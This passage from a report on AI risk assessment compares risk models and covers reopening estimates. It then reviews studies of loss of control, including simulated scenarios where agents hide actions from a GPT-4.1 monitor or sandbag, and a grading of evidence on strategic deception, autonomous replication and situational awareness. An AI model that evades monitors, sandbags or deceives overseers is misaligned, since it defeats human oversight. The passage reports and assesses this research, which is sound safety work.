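The workshop participants expected the field to need several risk models. Agreement between models with different structures would be convergent evidence, and disagreement could show which structural assumption matters most.

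Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement about which safeguard works best may be more useful than an accurate estimate of total damage. Suppose two risk models both multiply the number of attacks by the chance of success and the damage per success, but their estimates of the number of attacks differ by a factor of 100.

| Expected damage per year | Risk model A | Risk model B |
|---|---|---|
| No new safeguard | $1 million | $100 million |
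| Better detection, which halves the chance of success | $0.5 million | $50 million |
| Identity checks, which prevent 20% of attacks | $0.8 million | $80 million |

Better detection ranks highest in both risk models, because the disputed number multiplies every row and so cannot change their order. The absolute figures still matter if safeguards cost money. If better detection costs $5 million a year, that is more than the value of the harm it prevents under model A, but much less under model B. A regulator deciding whether a system exceeds a risk threshold would also need to know which figure was closer to the truth.

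In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, every epidemiological model ranked full reopening as the worst strategy, but the projected number of infections under that strategy varied widely. The modelling groups had written down their models' structures and assumptions, which made it possible to compare them, but the differences did not immediately explain why the projections varied.

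*Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* describes similar results for Ebola and foot-and-mouth disease. For foot-and-mouth, modellers could tell fairly early in an outbreak which measures worked better, even while their projections of its size still differed widely. But they were learning from the outbreak as it unfolded. Assessors of an unprecedented AI harm have no cases to learn from, so their rankings of measures may be less reliable.

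Risk models that share an assumption may give similar results even if the assumption is wrong. If three teams all assume that attackers use a system's public interface, all three may recommend better filters on that interface, and none will recommend stronger protection against theft. SaferAI's nine risk models share a formula and two benchmarks, so agreement among them would be weak convergent evidence. Teams would learn more if each chose its own structure and listed its own pathways before seeing anyone else's.

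Jackson and colleagues also suggest averaging the results of several risk models, as weather forecasters do. In the method they cite, Bayesian model averaging, each model's weight depends on how well it seems to predict. Forecasters can check this against past weather, but there are no outcomes yet for the AI catastrophes being modelled, so someone would have to choose the weights by judgement.

### When to reopen an estimate

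An estimate that was reasonable when the assessors made it can become wrong as AI systems, attackers and defences change. Jackson and colleagues consider this a more tractable problem than validation. They propose a tracking system that lists the assumptions behind each input, along with the evidence for them and how confident the assessors are. Whoever maintains the risk model can then check new information against the list. Applied to the grid example, the list might look like this:

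| Assumption | Event that should reopen it | Who would probably learn of it first |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups attempt an attack each year | A new campaign against utilities | Intelligence agencies and security companies |
| AI gives useful help half the time | A much more capable system, or a surprising test result | The developer |
| An attack succeeds 1% of the time with that help | An intrusion, or a change in defences | The utility |
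| Attackers use only the public interface | Theft of the system | The developer |

Workshop participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally preferred to update it after events like these rather than only on a fixed schedule. A yearly review could come months too late after a major release and waste effort when little had changed. But events can prompt a review only if someone notices them. Anthropic, for example, wrongly believed for months that its bioweapon filters covered its contractors. Giving every estimate an expiry date would be a useful backstop.

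Nobody listed in the table would see all four events, so what the risk model can take into account depends partly on who maintains it. Some participants wanted developers to produce at least the baseline risk models, and outside evaluators to validate, challenge or extend them with independent information. They also said an organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit it. A developer has the usage logs that could reveal a failed assumption, but it may lose a product launch if it reports one. Participants therefore suggested legal protection for people who disclose risks in good faith, and a neutral body to collect reports, like the one NASA runs for aviation safety.

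Another suggestion was a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to synthesise independently developed risk models. Jackson and colleagues note that governments with an interest in low estimates have pressured the climate panel, and they expect AI developers to have similar incentives. The participants also worried that there were too few people and too little money to keep risk models up to date.

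### Simulated loss of control

Loss of control occurs when an AI system operates outside effective human control and regaining control is very hard or impossible. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that the lack of relevant historical data makes this risk harder to measure. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore compared their estimates with failures in simulated environments.

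Their framework gives each AI model a score from 0 to 1 for misaligned motive (M), harm-enabling capability (C) and monitoring evasion (E). Each score is an average over several aspects, such as power-seeking, hacking skill or deception. There are 13 aspects in total, which the researchers measured with 29 test tasks. They then multiplied the three scores:

loss-of-control score = M × C × E

The product is small if any factor is small, which reflects their view that loss of control requires all three. The scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, but they are not probabilities, so a score of 0.10 does not mean a 10% chance of losing control.

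To test the scores, Huang and colleagues built 20 scenarios with 20 variants each. A case counted as a failure only if the agent did the harmful thing and the monitor, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, missed it. In one scenario, an agent has to summarise approved web pages and finds a link to private data. It fails if it opens the data and hides this from the monitor. Because the scenario involves curiosity, autonomy and sandbagging, the researchers used each model's scores on these to predict its risk.

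Across the 260 combinations of 13 models and 20 scenarios, the correlation between score and failure rate was 0.57, so the scores account for about a third of the variation in failure rates. Chance explains some of the rest, because a failure rate measured on 20 cases can easily be off by ten percentage points. When the researchers averaged over scenarios, the correlation across models rose to 0.84. With only 13 models, the 95% interval for this correlation is about 0.54 to 0.95.

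This is evidence that short, separate tests are informative about longer tasks in which several behaviours have to combine. The researchers also changed one of the factors by training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B against the three motives on which it had scored worst. Its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%, and to 22% when they also warned the monitor about the kinds of evasion the model used most. We would have little reason to expect these improvements if the framework's account of the causes were entirely wrong. A stronger test would measure the motive score again after training and check whether failures had fallen in proportion, as the multiplication implies.

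The simulations cannot show that the 13 aspects cover the risk, because Huang and colleagues built the scenarios from the same aspects. If they overlooked a route to loss of control, it is missing from both the score and the test. The correlation also does not measure how large the risk is. It would still be 0.57 if every failure were a thousand times rarer in real use than in the simulation.

It is also unclear whether the scenarios measure misaligned motives. In one published example, the agent is instructed to keep a hidden copy of some malicious code. An agent that complies may just be obedient, in which case its failure is partly construct-irrelevant variance. GPT-4.1 also judged whether the harmful act had taken place. As judge, it had the full record and was told what to look for, but an agent that fooled it in both roles would have counted as safe. Evading one monitor in a test environment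 is also far from permanently escaping human control. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic simulations are needed.

### Grading the evidence for loss of control

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) selected 19 earlier experimental studies and assessed their quality. The studies covered eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. Because some studies covered more than one property, there were 25 study-property pairs to grade. Three of the researchers graded each pair on three kinds of validity, adapting the framework of Salaudeen and colleagues, and settled nearly all disagreements by majority vote.

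| What they graded | Reasonable | Proceed with caution | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct validity: whether the study measures the property it claims to measure | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| Content validity: whether it covers the important aspects of that property | 1 | 24 | 0 |
| External validity: whether the findings would hold in real use | 0 | 24 | 1 |

A 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, which found that language models can often detect when someone is testing them, was one of the three that failed on construct validity. The public test questions may have been in the models' training data, so the study could have measured memory instead of the ability to detect a test.

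Uuk and colleagues then used fixed rules to turn each study's grades into a rating. If a study had any "insufficient" grade, they rated its evidence speculative. If it had two or three "reasonable" grades, they rated the property highly plausible or highly implausible, depending on what the study had found. They rated the remaining studies "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible". After combining the studies, they rated six of the eight properties weakly plausible, autonomous replication speculative, and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) weakly implausible. They call the case for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the event.

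No study received a "reasonable" grade for external validity, so a study could be rated above "weakly" only if it received that grade on both other criteria. Only one did, and it found evidence against situational awareness. Uuk and colleagues suggest that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties under realistic conditions. If so, the rating could remain "weakly plausible" however dangerous AI systems became, and a regulator who waited for stronger evidence might not act until after the harm had happened.

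The ratings also depend on how strict the graders are. When Uuk and colleagues considered stricter grading, five more properties became speculative. With more lenient grading, agency and strategic deception became highly plausible, and the rating for situational awareness changed direction.

All three graders agreed on 60% of the grades. But 79% of their individual grades were "proceed with caution", so graders choosing at random in those proportions would all agree about 49% of the time. Two standard measures of agreement that correct for chance gave quite different results, 0.24 (fair) and 0.67 (substantial). The graders were also not fully independent, since they could see language models' critiques of the studies.

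Uuk and colleagues excluded scenarios in which people gradually hand over decisions to AI until they can no longer oversee them. They also declined to combine the eight properties into one estimate, because no validated model specifies how the properties interact. The multiplication that Huang and colleagues use could be such a model, but their own study would probably get no better than "proceed with caution" for external validity.

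The two teams reached different conclusions about situational awareness. The models that Huang and colleagues tested averaged 0.71 on it, among the highest scores for any aspect of monitoring evasion. Most of those models are newer than the ones in the earlier experiments, which date from mid-2025 or before, so the ability may have improved. But Huang and colleagues also tested something different. They asked models to recognise stages of their own development and find monitoring scripts among other files, whereas some of the earlier studies tested what models know about their own inner workings. Giving both sets of tests to the same models, old and new, would show how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the definition of situational awareness.
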